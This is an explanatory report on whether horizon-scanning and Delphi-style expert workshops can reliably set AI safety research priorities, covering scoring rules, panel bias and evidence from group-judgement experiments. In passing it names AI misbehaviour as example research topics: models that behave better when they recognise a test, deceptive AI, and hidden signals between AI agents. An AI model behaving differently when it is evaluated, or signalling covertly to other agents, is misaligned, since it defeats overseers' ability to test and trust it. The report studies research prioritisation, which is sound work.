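# Horizon-scanning workshops as a way to set AI safety research priorities, and how reliable they are

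## What a horizon scan is and what AI safety would ask of it

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may become important and that few people yet recognise. Governments, companies and research bodies use it to gain warning time. In the workshop form, a panel of experts nominates candidate developments, scores them anonymously, discusses a shortlist and then scores again. The result is a list, often of ten to twenty items.

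Suppose a funder has money for a few lines of AI safety research (roughly, research into keeping AI systems from doing serious harm) and considers asking twenty or thirty experts to spend two days naming the topics that could make the biggest difference. It is unclear whether their list would be a good guide to what to fund, though the workshop would cost little compared with the grants and a board would probably like the list.

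People have already tried similar plans. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society brainstormed projects, merged the duplicates and scored the remaining projects for importance. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) came out of a three-day meeting of 30 experts on AI systems that act with growing independence, and the organisers did call that meeting a horizon scan. Singapore convened researchers in May 2026, openly aiming to draw public and private investment into the field, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

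### Scans, foresight and forecasts

In *Models of Horizon Scanning* (2015), Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues defined horizon scanning for the European Commission as a "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". In a typical recent example, *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, 18 specialists gathered candidate issues from colleagues, news, social media and recent papers, then narrowed them to ten.

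The Commission's definition covers weak signals and wild cards, among other things. A weak signal is an early, ambiguous hint of change. One example would have been the first report from a single laboratory that a model behaved better when it could recognise a test. The finding might have been very important, or it might have been a quirk of that model. A wild card is an unlikely event with very large effects, such as a war that suddenly stops most of the world's production of advanced chips.

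Foresight is the wider practice of exploring possible futures to guide present decisions. Cuhls (2020), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, calls it "the systematic debate of complex futures" and puts scanning at the start, to collect material before the debate and strategy. Kurogi (2025), in *第12回科学技術予測調査*, outlines Japan's latest national exercise, which covers the whole sequence in four parts over three years: a horizon scan, then work on the futures people would want, then a large expert survey, then scenarios.

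A forecast is narrower than a horizon scan. It is a statement that someone can later mark right or wrong, ideally with a probability and a date, such as "a 30% chance that the US Congress passes a licensing law for AI developers by the end of 2028". In its guide to the method, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge says that foresight explores a range of futures, while forecasting makes predictions about them. Nobody can mark a scan item like "AI agents that bargain with one another" right or wrong until someone specifies what would count as this happening and by when.

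Practitioners don't fully agree on what horizon scanning covers. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) treats it as a possible first step of foresight that can also stand alone. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of futures work on invasive species, is stricter. It says researchers often misapply the term, and that surveys of hot topics or priority issues are not in themselves horizon scans. This objection applies to AI safety because many alignment researchers, if asked what matters most, will name what they already work on. Their answers may be useful, but they show current opinion and don't come from a search for emerging issues.

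### Where the method comes from

The anonymous scoring rounds descend from the Delphi method, which the American think tank RAND developed in the 1950s. Its inventors wanted "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts, in the words of Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, gives three defining features:

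- Experts answer individually, usually by questionnaire, and the group never learns who said what.
- The organisers feed the answers back between rounds, usually as statistical summaries.
- The group's opinion is a statistical score, such as a median.

heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes the early experiment, in which Helmer and Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-size bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds they ranged from 167 to 360, so the highest answer was about twice the lowest, down from a hundred times.

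According to Nutrition Connect's *Delphi Toolkit* (2021), Delphi suits questions where nobody can work out the answer but experts know enough to do better than guessing. The toolkit also warns against using the method where researchers could collect data instead. In AI safety, it is doubtful that experts know enough to do better than guessing, at least on questions about systems that don't exist yet.

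Japan turned the technique into a national routine. Its government has surveyed experts on future science and technology roughly every five years since 1971 and has accumulated about 10,000 topics. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched them for "AI" and the Japanese term for artificial intelligence:

| Survey | Topics naming AI |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 13 |
| 1992 | 14 |
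| 1997 | 10 |
| 2001 | 5 |
| 2005 | 1 |
| 2010 | 0 |
| 2015 | 6 |
| 2019 | 29 |
| 2025 | 44 |

The paper matches the two humps to two booms in AI, one starting around 1980 and the other around 2010. Organisers settle the topics a few years before they publish, so the zero in 2010 reflects opinion in the late 2000s. A keyword search will also miss topics that describe AI under another name. Still, a large and careful national process produced no topics that mentioned "AI" by name just before the field took off, and many afterwards. The table seems to record what was in fashion.

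According to *Scanning the horizon for emerging environmental threats and opportunities*, conservation biologists took up scanning in 2008, and Bill Sutherland has led an annual scan of global conservation issues since 2009. Most later workshops resemble this series. For *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, 20 core participants drew on ideas from at least 369 people and began with 81 issues.

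### "Game-changer" is a label

None of these traditions has a procedure called a "game-changer exercise", and no published exercise appears to go by that name. In several exercises, "game-changer" refers to what participants are looking for, but its meaning differs considerably between them.

The 2021 UN food summit defined a game-changing solution as "a feasible action" that people could sustain and that would shift how food systems work, according to the wording reproduced in BI Norwegian Business School's *Global Case Competition*. The organisers of one track drew on consultations, a literature review and more than 400 submissions, then screened the proposals for impact, actionability and sustainability, according to the UN Food Systems Summit's *Synthesis Report of Game Changing Solutions* (2021). The Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition also asked about "game-changers" in food, for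 Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Mozambique, but the term did not change its procedure, which was an ordinary three-round Delphi.

The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* uses "game-changers" in yet another sense, for "critical variables whose trajectories are far less certain" than those of the big trends. These are uncertainties, not projects that someone could choose to carry out. The report gave no probabilities for its six game-changers, which the Council on Foreign Relations found frustrating, and without them no one can score the six now. *Game-changers and transformative social innovation* (2017), an editorial from a workshop of 25 scholars, uses the term for macro-trends that change the rules of the game, but reports that its own contributors conceived of their role differently. The European School of Social Innovation's *Are social innovations changing the game?* calls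 the notion blurry, which seems fair. The loosest use is in *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare, 2023), where six unrelated methods, from Delphi surveys to consulting individual visionaries, can all identify "game-changing innovations".

The wording matters to the funder because a panel asked for game-changers in AI safety could put "a treaty on training runs", "cheap open models" and "a working lie detector for neural networks" on the same list. The first is an action for governments, the second is a trend, and only the third is a research goal that a grant could pay for. Scoring them against each other from 1 to 1,000 wouldn't separate the research goals from the rest.

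### What the money could buy

AI safety research covers several kinds of work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, divides the technical part into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once they are in use. In this technical part, interpretability researchers study what a model is computing internally, scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose output people can't easily check, and evaluation researchers test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Governance research covers matters such as audits, standards and the institutions to enforce them. The *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) presented all four areas to more than 200 people. The field also overlaps with ordinary computer security. The *Singapore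 Consensus* notes that the agendas it merged use different definitions and classification schemes, so two experts who both give "oversight" a high score may be scoring different things.

### Three questions in one room

Participants in a workshop of this kind can easily confuse what will change, which changes would matter most if they happened, and which research most deserves additional funding.

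Scanning and forecasting can address, for example, whether AI agents that work for weeks without a person checking on them will become common. Whether it would be serious if they went wrong unnoticed is a judgement of importance, and someone could answer yes while thinking such agents are unlikely to become common. Neither answer settles whether to fund research on monitoring them, because AI companies may already be spending heavily on it, or more funding may not produce progress.

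A less important problem can be a much better use of funding, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose solving problem A would avoid 100 units of harm, and an extra $1 million raises the chance of solving it by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 units. Solving problem B would avoid only 20 units, but B is neglected, and the same money raises the chance of solving it by 2 percentage points, for an expected gain of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 units. A panel that scores importance alone will always rank A first because it is five times as important, even though funding B would avoid four times as much expected harm.

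The standard scan instead scores issues on both novelty and likely impact. In the 2014 conservation scan, an issue scored 1 if it was already well known, or if it was obscure but unlikely to have much effect. High scores went to issues that were both poorly known and likely to matter. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* likewise combined likelihood, impact and novelty into one score out of 1,000. This is sensible if the aim is to find what others have missed. But if AI safety adopted this scoring unchanged, a well-known unsolved problem, such as how to tell whether a model's stated aims are its real ones, would rank at the bottom, even though it might be the best use of additional funding.

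Cuhls's account of the foresight cycle separates these jobs. Its steps are gathering intelligence, making sense of it, selecting priorities and implementing them. Horizon scanning belongs mainly to the first step, with close ties to the second, so the funder's question begins roughly where a scan ends. Cuhls concedes that there is no evidence linking use of the cycle to success. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* moved from scenarios to risks to research directions, but other exercises cover only one of these. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, collected judgements from more than 270 experts about the risks themselves, which a funder would still have to translate into a list of grants.

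### Repeatability and accuracy

A scan can be good in two separate ways. It is repeatable if a second panel, or the same panel later, would produce much the same list. It is accurate if the items the panel chose turned out to matter and the ones it rejected did not. In *Delphi Assessment*, an early attack on the Delphi method from inside RAND, Sackman (1974) made both complaints, calling conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

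A horizon scan can be repeatable without being accurate. If two panels each pick ten items from the same longlist of 80 and agree on nine, the exercise is highly repeatable. It is still nearly useless if, five years later, only one item on either list has mattered, perhaps because everyone on both panels had read the same papers. If the panels instead share only two items, but seven of each panel's ten come to matter, repeatability is poor and accuracy looks excellent. Judging that accuracy also requires the base rate, which is the share of all the candidates that turned out to matter. If 56 of the 80 did, picking ten at random would also have got seven right on average.

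Agreement within one panel is neither of these things. Dalkey found that opinions in Delphi exercises usually converge from round to round, as the bomb estimates did, but that shows only that seven people moved closer together. Seven others might have settled on 1,000, and nobody ever checked the first panel's figure.

Real cases are harder to interpret than the imaginary panels. The 2020 bioengineering scan produced a substantially different list from its 2017 predecessor. This could mean that the method has poor repeatability, but the organisers had also recruited a more diverse panel, changed the methods and broadened the definition of the field, and three years had passed, any of which could explain the difference. There is little evidence on accuracy. The International Science Council's review of 79 publications found only one study that went back to evaluate a scan. An issue may also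 fail to arrive because people heeded the warning, and a simple count would record that as a miss.

Accuracy is even harder to assess for the funder's own question. Anyone can look back and see whether long-running agents became common, but deciding whether a grant to study them was the right choice requires judging what the same money would have done elsewhere.

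## How the workshop turns many nominations into a short list

Most of a horizon-scanning workshop takes place by email, over several months, before anyone meets. Panellists search for, nominate and score issues on their own, then meet to debate the issues that remain. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth annual conservation scan, in which 26 panellists began with 96 issues, discussed 35 and published 15. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used a similar procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

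| | Conservation 2026 | Bioengineering 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Panellists | 26 | 38 |
| Issues in the first scoring | 88 | 83 |
| Issues discussed | 35 | 41 |
| People at the workshop | 26 | 25 |
| Issues published | 15 | 20 |
| How organisers combined the scores | Median rank | Mean z-score |

### Scope and panel

Organisers start with a guiding question and decide how broad the field is, how far ahead to look and who will use the result. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, suggest a trial search at this stage. A US Forest Service team tried one, found "natural resources and the environment" too broad to scan, and narrowed the topic to forests. Time horizons vary. The 2026 conservation panel looked 5 to 10 years ahead, while *A horizon scan of future threats and opportunities for pollinators and pollination* covered 1 to 30 years.

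A workshop's scope can directly change its final list. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes a panel whose scores put "brain–machine interfaces" in the top 20. The panel then voted the topic out as not really biological engineering and replaced it with a slightly lower-ranked issue. Under the broader definition used in 2020, electronic probes that mimic neurons made the published list. The research behind the probes was also new, but the 2017 definition would have excluded them anyway.

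The organisers of the 2026 conservation scan dropped six submissions about shifts in government funding. The cuts were large, but they failed the novelty test because they were already happening and widely discussed. Organisers of an AI safety scan with the same rule would have to exclude, for example, a government's closure of its AI testing institute last month. That is fine as long as the funder knows about this gap and tracks such events some other way.

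A panel's shared blind spots are harder to fix than a badly drawn scope. A subject can't reach the longlist if nobody on the panel, and nobody they ask, follows it. All 20 experts behind *Emerging threats and opportunities to managed bee species in European agricultural systems* belonged to a single EU-funded project. In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, 11 of the 14 panellists held academic posts. The 2017 bioengineering panel came entirely from the UK and US. Its 2020 successor recruited from 13 countries, but 13 of the 38 panellists missed the workshop, including everyone from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia.

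An AI safety panel recruited from a few companies and the groups they talk to would have the same problem. It would also have a conflict of interest, because many of the people best qualified to rank research topics would also be applying for the research funding. One expert on the European pollinator scan withdrew from the author list over a conflict of interest after the work was finished, according to *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*.

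### Search and nomination

Each panellist in the 2026 scan submitted two to five issues, found through their own reading or by asking others. Together they consulted roughly 700 people. Sutherland and colleagues counted a social media post as one contact unless several people answered it, so the number of people reached was probably higher. Five of the 15 published issues came from people outside the panel. These issues included the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave across Ukraine and the effect of weight-loss drugs on how much farmland the world needs.

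Nominations vary widely in breadth, and broad ones have an unfair advantage. "Regulation of bioengineering" contains dozens of narrower issues, so anyone who cares about one of them has a reason to score the whole topic highly, even though it is too vague to act on. Wintle and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by sending panellists one example framed at five levels, from research that could either help or harm people (level 1, the broadest) to a single symposium about pausing "gain-of-function" experiments, one type of such research (level 5). They asked for something close to level 3, such as the changing regulation of those experiments. A rough AI safety equivalent might run from "deceptive AI" at level 1, through "models that behave better when they recognise a test" at level 3, to one laboratory's result on one benchmark at level 5.

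Organisers then merge duplicates. In the 2026 scan, the six exclusions and two mergers took the list from 96 to 88. The managed-bee organisers went further and grouped similar submissions by topic and by whether they were threats or opportunities, and the panel scored each group as a unit. Merging saves effort but makes items broader, which probably raises their scores. It also hides that two people had the same idea independently, which is useful evidence.

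### The first scoring

Each panellist privately gives every issue a single score out of 1,000 that combines novelty and impact (and, in bioengineering, plausibility). The bioengineering panel could not give two issues the same score. Because people get tired partway through 88 issues, the organisers of the 2026 conservation scan randomly assigned panellists one of three versions of the list, each in a different order.

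When panellists combine several criteria into one score, the result depends on how they weight each criterion. Suppose a panellist thinks an obscure problem deserves 900 for novelty and 300 for impact, and a famous one deserves 100 and 1,000. With equal weights, the obscure problem wins by 600 to 550. If impact gets 60% of the weight, the famous problem wins by 640 to 540. Panellists do this sum in their heads and submit only the total, so the organisers can't tell whether two people disagree about the problem or only about the weights.

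The *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* organisers considered scoring each criterion separately, but decided that this would burden the panel for little benefit and make the results harder to compare with 2017. They also decided against asking for uncertainty estimates, reasoning that experts are poor at judging their own uncertainty. Scoring 83 issues on three criteria would indeed be a burden. But a funder needs to know whether a topic scored well because it was serious or because it was unfamiliar, and can't tell that from a single score.

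People asked for novel issues also tend to choose important ones that everybody already knows, according to Wintle and colleagues' methods chapter. Organisers usually counter this by asking each panellist whether they had already heard of each issue. In 2026 the conservation organisers treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of the panel said yes, and three issues failed this test. The bioengineering organisers asked the same question but applied no cutoff and just showed the panel the percentages. On average, 69% of their panellists had already heard of each issue on the final list, so a typical issue on that list would have failed the conservation test.

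### How the scores become a list

Some panellists score everything between 450 and 700, and others use the whole scale. Adding up raw scores would give the second group more influence, so organisers convert the scores first. They can turn each panellist's scores into ranks, or into z-scores by subtracting the panellist's average from each score and dividing the result by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of that panellist's scores.

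The table shows the scores that five imaginary panellists gave four imaginary AI safety issues, with each panellist's ranking of the issue in brackets. Lower ranks and higher z-scores are better, and the winner under each rule is in bold.

| Issue | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Mean z-score | Mean rank | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hidden signals between AI agents | 580 (3) | 640 (3) | 500 (3) | 1,000 (1) | 950 (1) | **0.54** | 2.2 | 3 |
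| B. AI-written safety audits | 620 (1) | 700 (1) | 550 (1) | 50 (4) | 100 (4) | 0.25 | 2.2 | **1** |
| C. Insider theft of models | 600 (2) | 650 (2) | 540 (2) | 400 (2) | 500 (2) | 0.33 | **2.0** | 2 |
| D. Tampering with training data | 560 (4) | 500 (4) | 450 (4) | 200 (3) | 300 (3) | −1.12 | 3.6 | 4 |

If there is room for only one issue, the same scores produce different winners under different rules. A wins under mean z-scores, which both bioengineering scans used. C wins under mean ranks, which *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* used for its first scoring. B wins under median ranks, which the 2026 conservation scan used. Real scans have more panellists and more places on the short list, so the top few issues will often make it under any sensible rule, but the ones near the cut-off may not.

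Median ranks have the advantage that a panellist who scores rivals at 1 to help a favourite will hardly change the result. But they also hide strong minority views. P4 and P5 might be the only two panellists who understand hidden signalling between agents, and under the median rule their alarm would not affect the result. That seems a serious drawback for an exercise meant to pick up weak signals. A funder could at least check the spread of scores for each issue before discarding it. The 2020 bioengineering organisers published their anonymised score sheets, so anyone can test a different rule on the same scores.

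People still adjust the list after scoring. In 2026 the organisers merged one more pair of issues, removed one that raised ethical concerns and another that an earlier scan had covered, and added the next two in the ranking. Panellists could also argue for an issue that was too well known or ranked below 37th, and they saved one. Including the earlier exclusions and mergers, there were 12 changes that the scores did not determine. Most look reasonable, but they matter for repeatability because other organisers could easily have made different ones.

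### Checking, discussion and the second vote

Before the 2026 workshop, each panellist looked into four or five shortlisted issues that somebody else had submitted, so each issue had three or four checkers. The bioengineering organisers called their checkers "cynics" and assigned at least two to each issue. Organisers usually choose non-specialists deliberately. Wintle and colleagues explain in the methods chapter that non-specialists should have fewer preconceptions, and that the specialists will contribute what they know anyway.

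This check works well for a claim like "drones are leaving cable all over the countryside", which an intelligent outsider can verify in an afternoon. It is less convincing for much of AI safety. Specialists argue for months about whether an interpretability method detects a model's goals or only something that usually accompanies them. If the only specialist in the room is the person who nominated the method, the check may be weak.

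At the workshop, panelists discuss one issue at a time and score it privately straight afterwards. The bioengineering panel spent about ten minutes on each of its 41 issues, or nearly seven hours in one day. Whoever had proposed an issue had to wait until at least three other people had spoken, so that they could not set the tone of the discussion.

The same organisers secretly appointed four devil's advocates, telling two to nominate more speculative issues and two to argue against the dominant view during the discussion. Of the first pair's nine speculative nominations, six reached the shortlist and four the final 20. The organisers thought this disproportionately successful, since two ordinary panellists would expect to have about one issue in the final 20 between them. But the pair also submitted more issues than most panellists. Nine issues drawn at random from the longlist would have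 yielded about two in the final 20, so four is encouraging but not strong evidence.

The second vote can overturn the first. In the bioengineering scan, 11 of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. The organisers concluded that deliberation had shifted people's views, which probably explains some of the change. However, 13 of the original 38 scorers were absent the second time, and the change of voters alone would have moved some issues. People also give somewhat different scores when they repeat a task, even without discussion. Judging whether the new ranking was better than the old one requires evidence from experiments on group judgement.

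The chair has considerable influence over this process. Wintle and colleagues say that keeping a panel off familiar topics takes strong chairing, and they are probably right, but a strong chair who remarks that "we've all heard this one before" can lower 25 scores at once. Although secret voting protects panellists from public pressure to conform, a slanted summary can still sway them. Bill Sutherland, who leads the conservation series, also chaired the 2020 bioengineering workshop, so the two series are not fully independent tests of how the procedure works when different people run it.

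The panel can still change the list after the vote. The 2017 bioengineering panel merged two of its top 20 issues and made the brain–machine swap, while the 2020 panel reviewed its list and changed nothing. In the conservation series, someone other than the proposer usually redrafts each winning issue for publication. The bioengineering issues were published without ranks, grouped by when they might matter, because ranking them would have made small differences in score look more precise than they were. A funder with money for only three projects would therefore need the original scores to see which issues ranked highest.

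### Searching by machine

Reading is the slow part of a scan, and organisations have been automating it for years. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, analysts at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used to go through up to 800 articles a month, of which about 1% were useful. Their software now sorts millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics, and flags papers with only weak links to the rest. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in strategic foresight* (2025), a survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, most said they use AI in their work, and they valued it mainly for saving time. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) adds that some are uneasy about bias.

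Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), who work at a British centre that scans for new medical technology, describe two tools they built in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval*. One collects news articles in bulk. The other learns from an analyst's early decisions and moves similar documents to the top of the pile. The team replayed 12 finished scans to see how soon the relevant documents would have turned up. In theory, analysts could have skipped about 65% of the reading and still found 95% of the relevant documents, though the time saved depends on what the scan is looking for.

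In a live scan, though, nobody knows when they have reached 95%. With a cautious statistical rule for when to stop, the saving fell to 20%. In its basic form, the tool also did no better than reading in random order on a set of news articles about quantum technology. Many of these articles were about vague and distant uses, and those are the ones that people running a horizon scan most want to find. Adding a language model's judgements brought the saving to 29%, and removing the vague, distant articles raised it to 50%.

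Keyword searches have a related weakness, because the searcher needs some idea of what to type. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* kept human searching partly for this reason. People can pass on things that are not yet online or do not yet have a name.

Language models might get around the naming problem, since they can propose issues as well as sort documents. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI research in *BackTrend*. They took 25 topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, and traced them back to 66 lines of work that were faint at first and then grew quickly. Seven AI systems, including GPT-5.4, were asked to identify these precursors using evidence from before 2024. The best system's ten most confident answers covered only 18.5% of them.

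The task was easier than a real scan in one important way, because the systems were given the topic that would become big. Some may also have had training data from after 2023. But the score may understate performance, because when two annotators reviewed 100 of the answers that matched nothing on the reference list, one judged 57% of them plausible and the other 49%. There is no human score for comparison, and newer models may do better. Many of the errors were ones that panel organisers would recognise, such as answers that drifted to a neighbouring problem or were right in substance but too broad or too narrow. One system's coverage rose from 6.6% with no searches to 18.2% with eight rounds, then fell to 10.4% when it could search without limit. The benchmark also defines success by growth in publications and citations, which measures popularity and not necessarily importance.

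Models look more useful for expanding the longlist. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) used simulated participants to work through the consequences of four AI products, including a companion chatbot and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead person. They ran the same exercise with 42 experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom could ask an AI for suggestions. The software produced 103 distinct risks that spread through society. The experts came up with fewer and narrower risks, but other experts judged them more likely to happen. The software's risks were broader partly because the researchers filtered its output for society-wide risks. Seven senior specialists reviewed 85 of the software's risks and added 19 that it had missed.

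Fröhling and colleagues conclude that software should supply breadth and people should supply judgement, which fits the evidence so far. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) goes further by proposing to replace the experts' comments in a Delphi study with generated text. That would be a strange choice for setting AI safety priorities, because copies of one model, or different models trained on much the same text, are likely to share even more blind spots than a panel of colleagues does.

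While preparing for the 2026 workshop in the conservation series, the organisers realised that generative AI had written two of the submissions. They gave both extra scrutiny at the meeting, and neither made the final 15. This is weak evidence about their quality, since two issues picked at random from the shortlist of 35 would both miss the final 15 about a third of the time.

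## Whether structured groups judge better, and whether a second panel would agree

The second vote in the 2020 bioengineering scan overturned much of the first, but no correct list existed to show whether that was an improvement. Researchers have therefore tested groups mostly on questions with known answers, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. On these questions, structured groups tend to do a little better than open meetings. There is much less evidence on whether a second panel would reach the same answers.

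### What the rules should correct

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tied each feature of Delphi to a common fault of meetings. Anonymity should reduce the influence of dominant people, since groups tend to follow whoever talks most, and how much someone talks has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback should cut out what Dalkey called noise, meaning remarks that sound like problem-solving but serve the interests of the speaker or the group. Taking a median as the group's answer should reduce the pressure to conform, because nobody has to agree to it and every answer counts towards it. Iteration lets people use what they learn from the feedback, and anonymity lets them change their minds without embarrassment.

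The evidence for these mechanisms is patchy. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, reviewed 19 studies that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones, and 13 found no difference in the answers. But people filling in a questionnaire alone have no dominant colleague to worry about, so this is weak evidence about anonymity in a group. Horizon-scanning workshops are only partly anonymous anyway, since the votes are secret but everyone can see who is speaking.

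Feedback can also mislead panellists. OBrien cites three experiments in which researchers gave panellists made-up first-round results, and the panel's second-round average moved towards the made-up figure. An organiser who summarises the first round badly could therefore shift the final list without anyone noticing.

### Delphi against ordinary meetings

Dalkey ran his experiments at RAND in 1968, mostly with paid students from UCLA. He chose almanac questions because the students wouldn't know the answers but could make an informed guess. In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions. Each group discussed half the questions face to face and answered the other half through four rounds of questionnaires, so every question had one answer of each kind. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on the other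 seven. If each method were equally likely to be closer on any question, the questionnaires would still be closer on at least 13 about 13% of the time, so this result is weak on its own.

Dalkey's main result came from comparing answers to 220 questions before and after feedback. The group median became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the medians that changed became more accurate.

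Dalkey explained that people who kept their first answer (the "holdouts") had usually started closer to the truth than people who changed theirs (the "swingers"). Suppose the true answer is 100, the holdouts average 110, and an equal number of swingers average 200. The group's mean is 155. If the swingers all move to 155, the mean falls to 132.5, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything new about the question. Dalkey thought this explained only part of the gain, and that people also drew on knowledge they hadn't used the first time.

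The same process makes the answer worse if the stubborn people are wrong. With the holdouts at 200 and the swingers at 110, the mean rises from 155 to 177.5. This seems to be a real danger in AI safety, where the people least likely to change their scores may be those who have spent years on one research agenda, whether or not they are right about it.

The best-known early result in Delphi's favour came from Campbell's 1966 doctoral project, in which groups of graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the other groups on two. Sackman, Delphi's main critic at RAND, called this a straw-man comparison because the ordinary groups had no leader and had to follow a fixed timetable that matched the Delphi rounds. His objection seems fair, as does a second one, that the indicators partly moved together, so a group that correctly guessed the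 general direction of the economy would have scored well on many of them at once.

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted eight comparisons of Delphi with ordinary meetings, of which Delphi won five, lost one and tied two. Against a simple average of estimates from people who never interacted, Delphi won 12, lost two and tied two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. These counts give a narrow win the same weight as a large one. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two papers that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left Delphi with three wins, one loss and two ties against meetings. They also cite a 1991 review by Woudenberg that found only a slight advantage for Delphi.

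Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania. They formed 11 groups for each of four methods, mostly of four to six people, and asked ten questions whose answers were percentages. In one question, they told the students that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or over in 1900 and asked for the figure in 2000.

| Method | What the group did | Average error (percentage points) | Compared with meetings, question by question |
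|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answered twice, anonymously, with feedback and comments in between | 5.62 | Better on 2, no clear difference on 8 |
| Nominal group | Estimated alone, talked, then estimated alone again | 5.92 | Better on 1, worse on 1, no clear difference on 8 |
| Prediction market | Traded contracts whose final value was the correct answer | 7.07 | Worse on 3, no clear difference on 7 |
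| Ordinary meeting | Discussed the questions and agreed on answers | 7.21 | |

The overall differences between methods were not statistically significant, though with 11 groups per method, only a large difference would have reached significance. Delphi was the only method that clearly beat the average of its own members' first estimates. Averaging first estimates would have been almost as accurate as running the nominal groups or markets.

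The students' opinions of the methods did not match the results very well. They rated nominal groups highest on most measures and ordinary meetings second, though those in meetings had the least confidence in their answers. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement and also the most confidence. A board that asks participants whether a workshop went well will therefore learn whether they enjoyed it, but little about the quality of the list.

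Prediction markets did poorly here, possibly because traders could not explain their reasons to one another. But *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment in which markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems. A market can pay traders only once the outcome is known, and the question "which research most deserves another $1 million?" never has a known outcome. So a funder could use a market only for the forecasts behind a priority list, such as whether long-running AI agents will be common by a given year.

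Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) call meetings an inefficient and ineffective way to make forecasts and decisions. They recommend Delphi for almost any problem, unless it is too complex or too little is known about it. Much of AI safety could fall under that exception.

All these experiments also differ from what Delphi's inventors had in mind. Laboratory studies mostly use students, general-knowledge questions and very simple feedback, while a real panel has specialists who may each know something different. Rowe and Wright suspect that a well-run Delphi would do better than the laboratory versions. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, few validation studies exist, and these often leave out the relevant conditions.

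### Estimating, talking and estimating again

A horizon-scanning workshop is closer to a nominal group than to a pure Delphi exercise, because the panellists meet. It is also close to the IDEA protocol, which the bioengineering organisers used. IDEA follows the same sequence of private estimates, discussion and private re-estimates, and experts see one another's anonymous first estimates before the discussion. For questions about quantities, experts usually also give a lowest and a highest plausible value, which helps show whether two of them really disagree or are both just unsure.

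Older papers call IDEA's central sequence "estimate-talk-estimate", and experiments on it have given mixed results. According to Graefe and Armstrong's summary of the literature, Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that it beat both ordinary meetings and Delphi. Fischer found no difference from either in 1981, and Boje and Murnighan found no difference from Delphi in 1982. In Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment, it ranked between Delphi and meetings.

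One of Dalkey's experiments comes close to testing the discussion step by itself. He had 23 people answer 20 questions alone, see the group's median and quartiles, and answer again. They then discussed the questions in twos and threes and answered a third time. The silent feedback made eight medians more accurate and four less. The discussion made nine more accurate and eight less, so it barely helped overall. When Campbell brought his Delphi groups together for a discussion at the end, seven of their nine answers became less accurate. His other groups improved on six of nine in the same kind of session. Perhaps discussion helps people who haven't yet pooled what they know and makes their answers worse once they have, but nine answers are far too few to be confident.

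In another of Dalkey's experiments, panellists with unusual answers had to justify them, and the whole group read the justifications before answering again. This didn't make the answers more accurate. The result is a concern for horizon-scanning workshops, which spend most of their time on reasons, but Dalkey's panellists were students guessing facts such as the number of telephones in Africa, and they had few good reasons to share. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to help more when people hold different information. In an AI safety workshop, one panellist might have seen a model fail in an unpublished test, while another might know that a government is about to fund the same work. Sharing those facts could change everyone's scores for good reason. None of the experiments above tested a situation like that, so the case for the discussion step rests more on common sense than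 on data.

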